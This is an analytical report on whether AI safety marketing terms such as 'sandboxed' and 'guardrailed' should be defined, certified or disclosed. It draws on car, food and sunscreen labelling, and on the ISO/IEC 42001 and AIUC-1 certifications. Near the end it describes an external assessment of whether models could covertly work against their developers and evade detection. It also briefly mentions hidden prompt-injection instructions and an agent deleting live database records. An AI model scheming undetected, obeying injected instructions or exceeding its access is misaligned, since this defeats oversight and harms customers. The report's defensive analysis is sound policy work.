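
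California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later decided that Tesla's use of the same word was misleading. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars couldn't do that then or at the time of the decision in December 2025. *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, from Electrek, a news site openly scornful of Tesla's position, quotes the judge who heard the case. The judge placed "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading people with ambiguity, but called "Full Self-Driving" "unambiguously false".

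The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which is more accurate, although the qualifier somewhat contradicts the name.

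Tesla has sued to overturn the finding. It argues that the DMV never proved that the names confused anyone, although Electrek reports that Tesla's own poll found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused. Tesla also argues that the DMV had known about both names for years. It had raised this defence earlier, along with a free-speech argument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

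The Tesla case is weak evidence that shared definitions work, although people sometimes cite cars as proof. In its two announcements, the DMV described a violation of the law against misleading advertising and mentioned neither the naming law nor the SAE levels. The case looks much more like a success for the ordinary enforcement described in the previous section, though a slow one, since Tesla had been using "Autopilot" for about 11 years when it stopped.

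A fixed label might also have helped Tesla's customers sue as a group. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes this to a lack of proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. A compulsory label on every car would make that easier to prove. AI companies also make most of their safety claims on web pages, which they can rewrite at any time.

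### Vague praise, and the trouble with "natural"

The European Union restricts some vague words without defining them. Since September 27, 2026, its Directive 2024/825 has banned generic environmental claims to consumers, such as "eco-friendly" and "green", unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Qualifying for the EU Ecolabel is one way to do that. A seller can also avoid the ban by specifying in the same place what the claim means. For example, "climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but a company can say that it makes the packaging entirely with renewable energy, if that is true.

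This approach resembles Ferguson's reasoning about "bias", since the seller has to sort out the ambiguity. But it applies to every seller at once, and a regulator doesn't have to show what buyers thought "eco-friendly" meant. An equivalent for AI would remove "safe and responsible AI" from a home page unless the company explained the phrase in the next line. For "guardrailed", the next line might be "A second AI model checks each answer for instructions on making weapons." That sentence gives no error rate, but it would at least distinguish the product from one whose only guardrail is a written instruction to behave.

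American food law shows what can happen when regulators neither define a vague word nor restrict it. The FDA has no formal definition of "natural", only an informal policy that a natural food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people wouldn't normally expect in it. The policy doesn't cover pesticides or methods such as irradiation, so a shopper may pay extra for "natural" crisps in the mistaken belief that they are free of pesticides. The FDA asked the public in 2015 whether and how to define the word, but it hasn't adopted a definition.

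The food label "natural" is hard to define because people use it for several qualities that don't always go together. A potato can be free of additives and covered in pesticide. "Gluten-free" concerns one substance, and even people who disagree about whether 20 parts per million is the right limit agree on what to measure. Whether fixed meanings can work for AI depends largely on which of these labels the AI terms resemble. "Aligned" is very like "natural", because its meaning depends on whose values the system follows and which behaviours the developer checked. "Private" covers at least seven promises, but most of them are fairly definite once someone separates them. "Sandboxed" also covers several things, most of which are facts an engineer could look up.

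### Slow rules and free speech

The FDA called "waterproof" false or misleading in 1993. It issued a final sunscreen rule in 1999, postponed it in 2000 and suspended it indefinitely in 2001. It proposed a new rule in 2007, which drew nearly 2,900 public submissions. The ban on the word took effect in June 2012, and the smallest products had another year to comply. An AI company could introduce and retire dozens of products in 19 years.

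Most of the delay, however, came from the FDA's effort to settle on a test for protection against UVA, a type of ultraviolet light that the original SPF test largely ignored. The decision on "waterproof" was part of the same rule, so it was delayed too. A regulator who wanted to define "sandboxed" could avoid a similar delay by leaving "aligned" for a later rule.

Keeping a rule up to date takes time as well. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) added the ingredient bemotrizinol to the sunscreen rules, more than 20 years after accepting it for review. A new sunscreen ingredient deserves more caution than a new kind of virtual machine, but AI definitions would need frequent revision. If a regulator had required the whole agent to run inside a virtual machine, Anthropic would have lost the right to call Cowork sandboxed when it moved the agent out, even though the code the agent executed still ran inside.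 A definition based on what the code can reach would still have worked after the change.

California's naming law avoids one kind of uncertainty by adopting SAE's definition of Level 2 as it stood in April 2021. If SAE improves the definition, the law stays the same until legislators amend it. *SB 1315*, another California bill, about driving test questions, refers to the same standard "as may be revised". That wording keeps the law current but lets a private association change what it means. SAE's members include employees of carmakers, and a standards body for AI would certainly include employees of AI companies.

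In the United States, a rule about words must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects advertising to some extent. In 2011, after two submissions objected to its limits on claims that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, the FDA replied that the Constitution doesn't protect false or inherently misleading advertising at all. To restrict other advertising, the government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. Requiring a seller to add information is easier to justify. The FDA argued that it only had to show that the extra information was reasonably related to protecting public health.

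The FDA concluded that its own rule passed. A ban on "sandboxed" would be much harder to defend than one on "waterproof", because many products are sandboxed in a sense that programmers accept. The government could more easily defend a rule that let companies keep the word but required them to state a few plain facts beside it.

### What the AI vocabularies define

Several standards bodies have already published AI vocabularies. The broadest is ISO/IEC 22989, which the two main international standards organisations issued in 2022. It covers general concepts such as "AI system", "robustness" and "transparency". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI and defences against them. It gives engineers shared terms such as "prompt injection", which refers to an attacker slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. ETSI, a European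 standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025.

None of these sets a minimum that a product must meet before its seller can call it sandboxed, guardrailed, private or aligned. The closest thing to a definition of "sandboxed" is in NIST's glossary of computer security, which is not specific to AI. It roughly describes a restricted environment that stops potentially malicious software from accessing anything it isn't authorized to use. This definition is sensible for engineers but wouldn't protect a buyer, because an operator could authorize the program to read every file and contact every website and still meet it.

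ETSI defines guardrails as predefined constraints or rules that control what an AI system produces and does. This definition is a problem because it is about as broad as the way people already use the word.

The word "sandbox" also has a regulatory meaning, which a standard vocabulary would have to keep separate from the technical one. Under the EU's AI Act, an "AI regulatory sandbox" is a programme in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. A start-up could truthfully say its medical assistant was "in a sandbox" while the assistant ran on an ordinary computer with no isolation.

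Privacy has a more encouraging example. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about statistics or models that someone computes from many people's data, and NIST published guidelines for evaluating it in 2025. The idea is that adding or removing one person's data should barely change the results. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*, a method *M* must satisfy

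Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including your data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little. A seller could accurately describe both systems as "differentially private". So even an exact definition may not help buyers unless the seller also states ε, as sunscreen makers have to state how many minutes the water resistance lasts.

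### Ninth on the list

Experts in AI security seem to think clearer terms would be worth having but not especially urgent. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society on what the field should do next. They began with interviews, then held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored the proposals. Seven other experts judged how difficult each proposal would be to carry out.

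The researchers ranked the proposals by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and accounts for how much others are already doing. Effort includes money and the difficulty of getting organisations to cooperate. A standard taxonomy of AI security terms came ninth for cost-effectiveness and didn't make the top ten for importance. Technical security standards came seventh for cost-effectiveness, and an online hub for security resources came first.

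Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the results, which they disclose at length. Gekker and two senior figures on the project work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems. Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop, and the researchers acknowledge that the recommendations on testing, audits and standards could expand its market. Another researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The research organisation RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

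These interests are a good reason to be careful about the second most cost-effective proposal, specifications for testing AI systems with simulated attacks, because Irregular sells such tests. They matter less for the taxonomy, which wouldn't bring Irregular much business and isn't listed in the disclosure among the recommendations that might.

The small number of participants is a bigger problem. With 14 people scoring, one or two changes of mind could plausibly have moved the taxonomy to seventh or off the list. The ranking may also understate the value of clear terms to ordinary buyers, because the proposal is meant to help specialists understand one another. Someone reading a product page can't settle what "sandboxed" means in a short conversation, as two security engineers could.

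### A sample rule for "sandboxed"

"Sandboxed" is probably the easiest of the four words to regulate, because most of what buyers need to know is factual. The sunscreen label, which states how many minutes the water resistance lasts, is a better model than the organic label. The rule below likewise requires sellers to disclose specific facts, rather than dividing products into good and bad.

> A seller may call an AI product "sandboxed" only if the code that the AI runs has tighter limits than an ordinary program on the same computer, enforced by something the code cannot control. Next to the word, the seller must state which files the code can read and which it can change, which sites it can contact, and which passwords or keys it can use and for what. The statement must describe the default settings and say "no limit" wherever there is none.

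The comparison with an ordinary program is needed because every program on a modern computer has some limits, such as not being able to open another user's files. Without the comparison, a company could call anything sandboxed. Written instructions to the model wouldn't count as sandboxing either. The rule leaves out the other layers in georgebuilds' taxonomy, such as logging and memory limits, to keep the statement short enough for people to read.

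Two invented products show how the rule might work. One is a bookkeeping assistant that runs its code in a virtual machine on the seller's servers. The other is a programming agent that runs on the customer's laptop, where the operating system restricts it. Both sellers now write "fully sandboxed" on their home pages. Under the rule, they would also have to print the following.

| | Bookkeeping assistant | Programming agent |
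|---|---|---|
| Files | Reads and changes only copies of files you upload | Reads all your files, changes only those in the project folder |
| Network | No limit | One code-sharing site |
| Passwords and keys | None | Your company database password, which lets it read, change and delete records |

Both products qualify, and a buyer can now see that they have nearly opposite weaknesses. The bookkeeping assistant can't damage the customer's own files, but a malicious program could send the uploaded accounts to anyone on the internet. The programming agent's network access is much more restricted, but one bad command could erase the customer database. An accountant with confidential clients should be wary of the bookkeeping assistant, and a company with a live database should think hard before giving the programming agent the database password.

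A minimum standard would have worked worse. If the rule required a restricted network, the bookkeeping assistant could not use the word, but the agent that can erase a database still could. A ban on powerful passwords would have the opposite result. Neither product would meet both requirements, and many useful agents would also fail, because an agent usually needs access to something valuable to do its job. Companies would then switch to "contained" or "isolated", and the regulator would have to cover those synonyms too, as the FDA did with "without gluten".

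Readers still have to combine the statement's lines to see the risk. The programming agent can read every file on the laptop, including last year's tax return, and it can contact a site where people upload files, so it could publish the tax return. A security engineer would notice this immediately, but many customers wouldn't, because each line about the agent's files and network looks fairly reassuring by itself. A better draft would add a line answering the question "Can the code send out what it reads?", and the answer would be yes for both products.

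The remaining weakness is that the seller writes every line of the statement, and adding more lines can't fix that. Two companies could print identical statements even if one had a well-maintained virtual machine and the other was more than a year behind on security fixes.

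## The view that independent certifiers should vouch for the claims

An expert with access to both companies' systems could probably find the out-of-date virtual machine in an afternoon. Customers don't have that access, and most wouldn't know what to look for if they did. Supporters of certification want a competent, independent party to inspect the systems on everyone's behalf and publish the result in a simple form, such as a mark on the product page.

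Independent certification would also save work. A hospital, a bank and a school that are considering the same assistant might each send the seller a long security questionnaire, and the seller could answer all three with one good audit. Careful sellers would benefit too, because a certificate would distinguish them from careless rivals who copy their wording.

Rune Kvist runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he says in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The comparison is a good argument for independence, but it sets a high standard. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, one of the main American crash testers, which normally buys its cars from dealers. In most certification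 schemes, the seller picks and pays the tester and decides which product to submit.

Gekker and colleagues consulted AI security experts, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, above shared terminology. However, Irregular, which helped design the exercise, sells audits.

### How a scheme works, and who pays

Before the seller of the bookkeeping assistant can get a certificate, somebody has to write the requirements. Committees of experts write international standards, and standards bodies earn money by selling copies. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so an AI company can pay its own staff to help write the rules its products will have to meet.

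Somebody also has to check the certifiers, or anyone could sell certificates. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, do this. They charge the certifier a fee, examine its staff and procedures, and usually watch it carry out an audit.

The seller then chooses a certifier, agrees on what the audit will cover, and pays for it. If the certificate covers how the company is run, the auditors read its policies, interview staff, and look for records showing that people follow the policies. If it covers the product, testers try to make the product fail. The seller usually gets a chance to fix any problems before the certifier decides. A seller that passes receives a certificate and often the right to display a mark.

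The certifier comes back for surveillance visits, again at the seller's expense. If it finds serious problems that the seller doesn't fix, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the seller has to stop using the mark. A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses a customer. A buyer who saw the mark a month earlier may never hear about the withdrawal unless the certifier keeps a public list.

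Buyers pay for certification only indirectly, through the price of the product, and don't choose the certifier, so a strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one. Accreditation is partly a defence against this, since a certifier that passes everyone risks losing it. Some web privacy seals had no such supervision, and their record is poor.

### Certifying the company

The best-known certificate in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. For example, the organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign people to deal with those risks, and review whether its measures work. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for a filter or require the use of a sandbox.

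*What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, describes a two-stage audit. The auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check how well it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly upkeep.

Certifiers started work before they had rules written for AI. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American audit firm. The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025, after BSI, the British standards body, had certified KPMG Australia and others. The standard covers subjects including conflicts of interest and the technical knowledge that auditors need (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). The supply of certifiers is still growing, and in September 2026 the joint accreditation body of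 Australia and New Zealand approved its fourth certifier for this work, an Australian company (Lagonsin, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, 2026).

A well-managed company can still sell a weak product. The bookkeeping company could follow a written procedure for approving network access, approve an open internet connection, and still deserve its certificate. A two-person start-up with a closed network but no paperwork would fail the audit.

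The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a company that has to show an auditor how it handles known flaws is probably less likely to leave one unfixed for 471 days. But the certificate is only indirect evidence about any particular sandbox. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that it does not guarantee the safety, legality or performance of any specific AI system.

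UL, an American testing company that grew out of the insurance industry, sells a separate certificate for AI products. According to AI CERTs, applicants give UL architecture diagrams, source code and data from real use, and UL reviews them, watches demonstrations and visits the site. The certificate also lasts three years, but UL can suspend it if the product changes.

### What a certificate holder can advertise

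A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can truthfully say that a named certifier has certified its AI management system to that standard. It can't truthfully say that its assistant is "certified safe", because the certificate covers only the management system.

The general international rules for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, are meant to keep certification of a management system distinct from certification of a product. Certifiers must forbid clients to put the mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any other way that suggests the product itself has passed. UL's terms likewise allow customers to mention UL in advertising only under its conditions. These limits are contractual, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing the certificate.

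Consumer law also limits how sellers can use certification. In the United States, the FTC would look at the net impression, so a seller could deceive people by putting a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 badge beside the words "AI you can trust with your accounts". The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices more specifically bans traders from displaying a trust mark without authorization, and from claiming a private body's approval without complying with the terms of that approval. A seller that breaks a certifier's advertising conditions may therefore also be breaking the law, at least if its customers are consumers.

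The remaining problem is that people misunderstand accurate badges. "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" at the foot of a product page may be lawful, but few visitors will know that it refers to how the company manages AI. Adding "This certificate covers how we manage AI, not how safe this product is" would help, but a seller has little reason to do so voluntarily.

Certifiers don't always encourage such modesty in their own marketing. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promotes a different certificate, for AI agents, as a way to show that the agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". BSI audits the organisation's policies, processes and operational controls, but someone else tests the agent.

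### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

That certificate is AIUC-1, which Kvist's company launched in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some require paperwork, such as a plan for when the AI fails, and others require tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one that requires outside testing at least every three months for harmful outputs, including angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception.

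Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that an assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor. The company seeking certification and AIUC decide which agent to assess and look for gaps in its protections. AIUC helps the company fix them, then attacks the agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys malicious instructions hidden in text. An auditor reviews all the evidence. The auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*.

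Mindgard, which sells testing for AI systems, puts the number of attack scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained*. It cautions that many are variations on the same attack, and that what matters is whether they suit the agent. A voice assistant and an agent that writes code have very different weaknesses, so thousands of spoken attacks would reveal little about whether the coding agent's sandbox is secure.

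This is much closer to what the buyer of an agent wants to know than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. But the two schemes divide the work differently:

| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | International standards committees | AIUC, with advice from outside experts |
| Approving the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Testing the product | Nobody | AIUC |
| Auditing the evidence | The certifier | An approved audit firm |
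| Issuing the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| Arranging insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares the certification to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. The seller also chooses its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business.

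Another concern is that AIUC helps fix the gaps. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify, because people tend to approve of their own advice. AIUC's help may well produce safer agents, but it gives the company running the test a stake in the result before the test begins.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, since they lose money if certified agents cause damage. This is a reasonable argument, but Mindgard points out that AIUC reportedly isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies and earns commission, while a partner pays the claims. In an invented example, AIUC earns $15,000 for arranging a policy, the agent causes a $2 million loss, and the partner pays for it. AIUC might lose a bonus and, after enough bad policies, the partner, but that is a weaker incentive than having to pay the claim.

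Insurance also pays only for losses the policy covers. If an agent quietly shows employees' private messages to their employer, the employer may have nothing to claim for, and neither AIUC nor the insurer loses anything.

AIUC's backers have their own interests. The first investors, who put in $15 million, included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models power many of the agents that AIUC might certify. Kvist also used to work at Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has since raised $40 million. Investors generally want a company to grow, and a certifier that fails most applicants will find it difficult to grow, though none of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

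The scope of a certificate can mislead buyers even if the testing is excellent. As Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which agents to submit. A company with five agents could get only the one that books meeting rooms certified and put the mark on its home page. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety requirements. Mindgard, however, describes safety as one of the areas where companies have to withstand attacks.

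More companies are adopting the scheme. Since July 2026, certified companies have been able to display the AIUC-1 mark in a public registry that buyers of cloud services already use (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In November, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Some of the well-known companies connected with the scheme are advisers, however. Mindgard lists Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies "signing up" but elsewhere describes them as helping to develop the standard, which doesn't show that their own agents have passed.

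Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs the widely used SOC 2 security report, became AIUC's partner in October 2026. The partnership could answer part of Zeltser's criticism if it gives the accountants real control, for example over who may audit. If they only lend their name, the certificate would be more persuasive but no more independent.

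For now, ISO/IEC 42001 separates roles better, while AIUC-1 addresses the more useful question. Buyers would be better off than with either standard if they could get AIUC-1's tests from someone who has no part in selling the certificate or the insurance.

### Security labels for household devices

Governments have more experience with labels for the security of cameras, routers and other connected devices. They have chosen three quite different arrangements.

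| | Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | US Cyber Trust Mark | CE marking under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Began in October 2020 | Rules adopted in March 2024, still incomplete in April 2026 | Main requirements due to apply from December 2027 |
| Voluntary? | Yes, except for Wi-Fi routers | Yes | No |
| Who checks | The developer at levels 1 and 2, plus a laboratory at levels 3 and 4 | Accredited laboratories and label administrators | The manufacturer, for most products |

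Singapore's label has four levels. At level 1, the developer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password and receiving security updates. Level 2 adds a declaration that the developer considered security throughout the design. For level 3, a laboratory examines the software for known weaknesses, and for level 4 it also tries to break into the device. Singapore has labelled hundreds of products, and several countries, including Germany and Finland, recognise the label.

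The levels would transfer well to AI because they separate a seller's declarations from claims that a laboratory has tried to break. "Sandboxed, level 1" could mean that the seller had filled in the statement of files, network access and passwords, while "level 4" could mean that professional attackers had failed to get around those limits. A shopper who didn't know the system might still mistake level 1 for a low grade from an expert, even though no expert had examined the device.

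The American mark shows that problems with the companies running a scheme can stall it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) designed the mark for wireless consumer devices and chose UL to run the programme. In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, according to Neenan (2026). Another company chosen to issue labels left in August, and UL stepped down in December, according to a later FCC notice. In April 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named a replacement for UL. The FCC's announcement (2026) still referred to finalizing the programme, two years after the rules. A seller of secure cameras who hoped to stand out with the mark would have waited all that time.

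The European approach is compulsory but relies mostly on manufacturers to assess their own products. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it will cover the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The Act requires a third-party assessment only for some riskier categories, including the software that runs virtual machines and containers. Many AI sandboxes depend on this software. An agent doesn't need the third-party assessment just because it contains such software, and open-source makers can avoid it by publishing their technical documentation. The Act also generally doesn't apply to services that people use only through a website, so many chatbots will fall outside it.

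Who issues a label may matter as much as the testing behind it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, mostly software and AI practitioners, trial labels for the performance and energy use of AI models. The credibility of the labelling authority was one of the two main influences on their trust. Participants were divided over whether companies should certify themselves. One called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The volunteers, some of whom had worked with the researchers, don't represent the public, and the labels weren't about safety.

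### When the product changes every week

A camera may keep the same hardware for years, but an AI company can change its product every week. A company that does so will release about 156 versions during a three-year certificate. If the certifier tests once a year, it tests three of them, or about 2%. Most updates change very little, so the other 153 may be just as safe, but the certifier has no direct evidence that they are.

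The seller may not know that something has changed, because many agents run on another company's model, and that company can alter it without asking. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, AIUC agreed that unexpected changes by providers are among the risks of AI in finance.

One reply is to make certificates expire sooner. According to Mindgard, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests every three months to keep it. Four tests a year would cover about 8% of the versions of an agent updated weekly, but the delay in finding faults matters more than that percentage. If an update breaks a guardrail, quarterly testing will find the fault after about six weeks on average, compared with six months for yearly testing.

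Failing a test should also have consequences, but Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test, and no published deadline for the seller to fix it. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Expense is another drawback, since a large company can afford four rounds of testing a year much more easily than a small one.

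Another reply is to retest after particular kinds of change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* require independent assessments "in response to significant changes or emerging risks", and its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* ask for yearly audits that include material changes. But it is hard to decide which changes are significant, and if the decision is left to the seller, a company in a hurry will classify very few changes that way.

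The EU's AI Act faces the same problem with its high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change often and that the rules have to account for this. EU officials are still writing guidelines on what counts as substantial, and lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

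A certifier could require a new test of a sandbox after only a few changes: to the isolation software, the files the code can reach, the default network setting or the passwords the code can use. A new model wouldn't normally change any of these, so the certificate could stay valid through most model updates, although a much more capable model might find a way out that its predecessor had missed. Claims about guardrails become outdated more easily. Trained refusals depend on the model itself, so a certificate for them should end when the model changes.

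The third reply is continuous monitoring. Software could check every hour that the sandbox's network is still closed, and alert the certifier if it isn't. This works well for settings a computer can read, but monitoring behaviour is harder, because somebody has to judge whether an answer was harmful, and by then a customer may have received it. Some AI developers have gone further and let outside assessors work inside the company.

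Monitoring can also weaken a promise of privacy, because a certifier that reads live conversations to check the guardrails is another outsider with access to them. The certifier could instead send its own test messages to the live product, without seeing any customer's messages. The test messages would have to look like ordinary ones, or a dishonest seller could recognise them and route them to a safer version of the product.

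## The view that companies should publish specifics

Some people want companies to publish what they tested, how they tested it and what failed. Even a certifier that no seller can fool usually tells buyers only that a product passed, and these people would rather know which attacks the certifier tried and which succeeded. They think it is too early to standardize the meaning of "sandboxed" or attach a seal to it.

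They argue partly that a definition can be out of date before a committee finishes it. A standard can also preserve a bad method. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside testers often examined only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out that a model can do damage inside the company developing it long before then. Apollo had a reason to criticize this kind of testing, because it was preparing to offer a more thorough kind. Still, a standard written two years earlier would probably have required the old kind, and companies could now be passing it easily.

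Supporters also fear that standards favour large companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity to evaluate AI. If a standard required evaluation on anything near that scale, a two-person start-up couldn't meet it, but it could easily publish an honest page about the 50 attacks it tried.

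A single word also leaves out how a test was done. Khlaaf gives the example of "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term usually means coaxing harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can update it. A buyer who reads "red-teamed" on a product page can't tell which of these happened, or what the attackers were allowed to try.

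These arguments are most convincing against a fixed standard for "aligned" or "guardrailed", because the methods are new and many benchmarks are weak. They are less convincing against one for "sandboxed", because buyers will probably still want to know in twenty years whether a program can open a network connection.

### Saying where a product is meant to work

Khlaaf, who also wants developers to stop confusing alignment with safety, suggests that they state a system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it is meant to work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that can safely drive itself on a highway in clear weather may not cope with city streets or a storm, so its maker should say which conditions it was built for. Aviation regulators similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf thinks it is unproductive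 to begin by assessing a general-purpose AI model for every conceivable task, and wants a separate assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf's version for AI has five headings, which roughly cover what the system is for, who is involved, how harm could get in, which groups of people it could treat unfairly, and what it could damage. The table shows example entries for an invented coding assistant.

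| | Designed for | Not designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Writing and repairing web applications in Python and JavaScript | Software that could injure someone if it failed, such as a heart monitor's |
| People | Programmers who read each change before accepting it | People who can't read code, or overnight runs with nobody watching |
| Routes for harm | Code written by the customer's own staff | Code and web pages from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions |
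| Unfair treatment | Software that makes no decisions about people | Programs that rank job applicants or set insurance prices |
| What it can damage | A copy of the code and a test database of made-up records | Live databases and the passwords to them |

The second row may be the most useful to a buyer. Khlaaf complains that people who mention a "human in the loop" often don't say what the human is supposed to do. Here the human reads every change, so a buyer knows it will still need programmers.

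The company then goes through the headings looking for hazards. Suppose a programmer gives the assistant the password to the live database, and the assistant deletes thousands of customer records. In Khlaaf's scheme, the company rates the severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and the likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). This hazard might get a 2C, meaning it is critical and will probably happen several times. The company could then make the assistant reject passwords for live databases, which might lower the rating to 2E. The company repeats the process until it has dealt with every risk it considers unacceptable.

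The weak part of a rating such as 2E is the letter, which represents how likely a failure is. Khlaaf concedes that nobody has a good method for estimating how often an AI system will fail, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A company that publishes a 2E should therefore explain how it chose the E.

A company can also use an operational design domain to excuse failures. It could advertise an assistant that "builds anything" and then, after an accident, produce a document saying the assistant was designed for very few uses. A carmaker can program a car to drive itself only on highways, but a coding assistant may be unable to detect that its code will end up in a heart monitor. Buyers need to know which limits the product enforces and which the company only states. In the table, the company could block the live passwords, but it can't make a programmer read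 every change.

### System cards and safety cases

AI companies' system cards report test results but usually don't explain why those results should be enough to show that a system is safe. A safety case goes further by giving a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step and the assumptions stated. OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes a programme of outside assessment meant to complement them.

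One of those assessments shows how the claims in such an argument depend on each other. Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will check four claims: that training didn't encourage this behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because clean results would prove much less if a model could plot undetected. Someone who saw the same results in a system card might not notice how much they depend on that assumption.

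The law already requires some disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, along with European rules. It covers how OpenAI handles risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Those risks matter more than a bookkeeping assistant's network settings, but an accountant with confidential clients would still have to ask about the settings.

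### Outsiders inside the companies

A company that writes its own safety case can leave out anything that weakens it. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders access so they could check for themselves.

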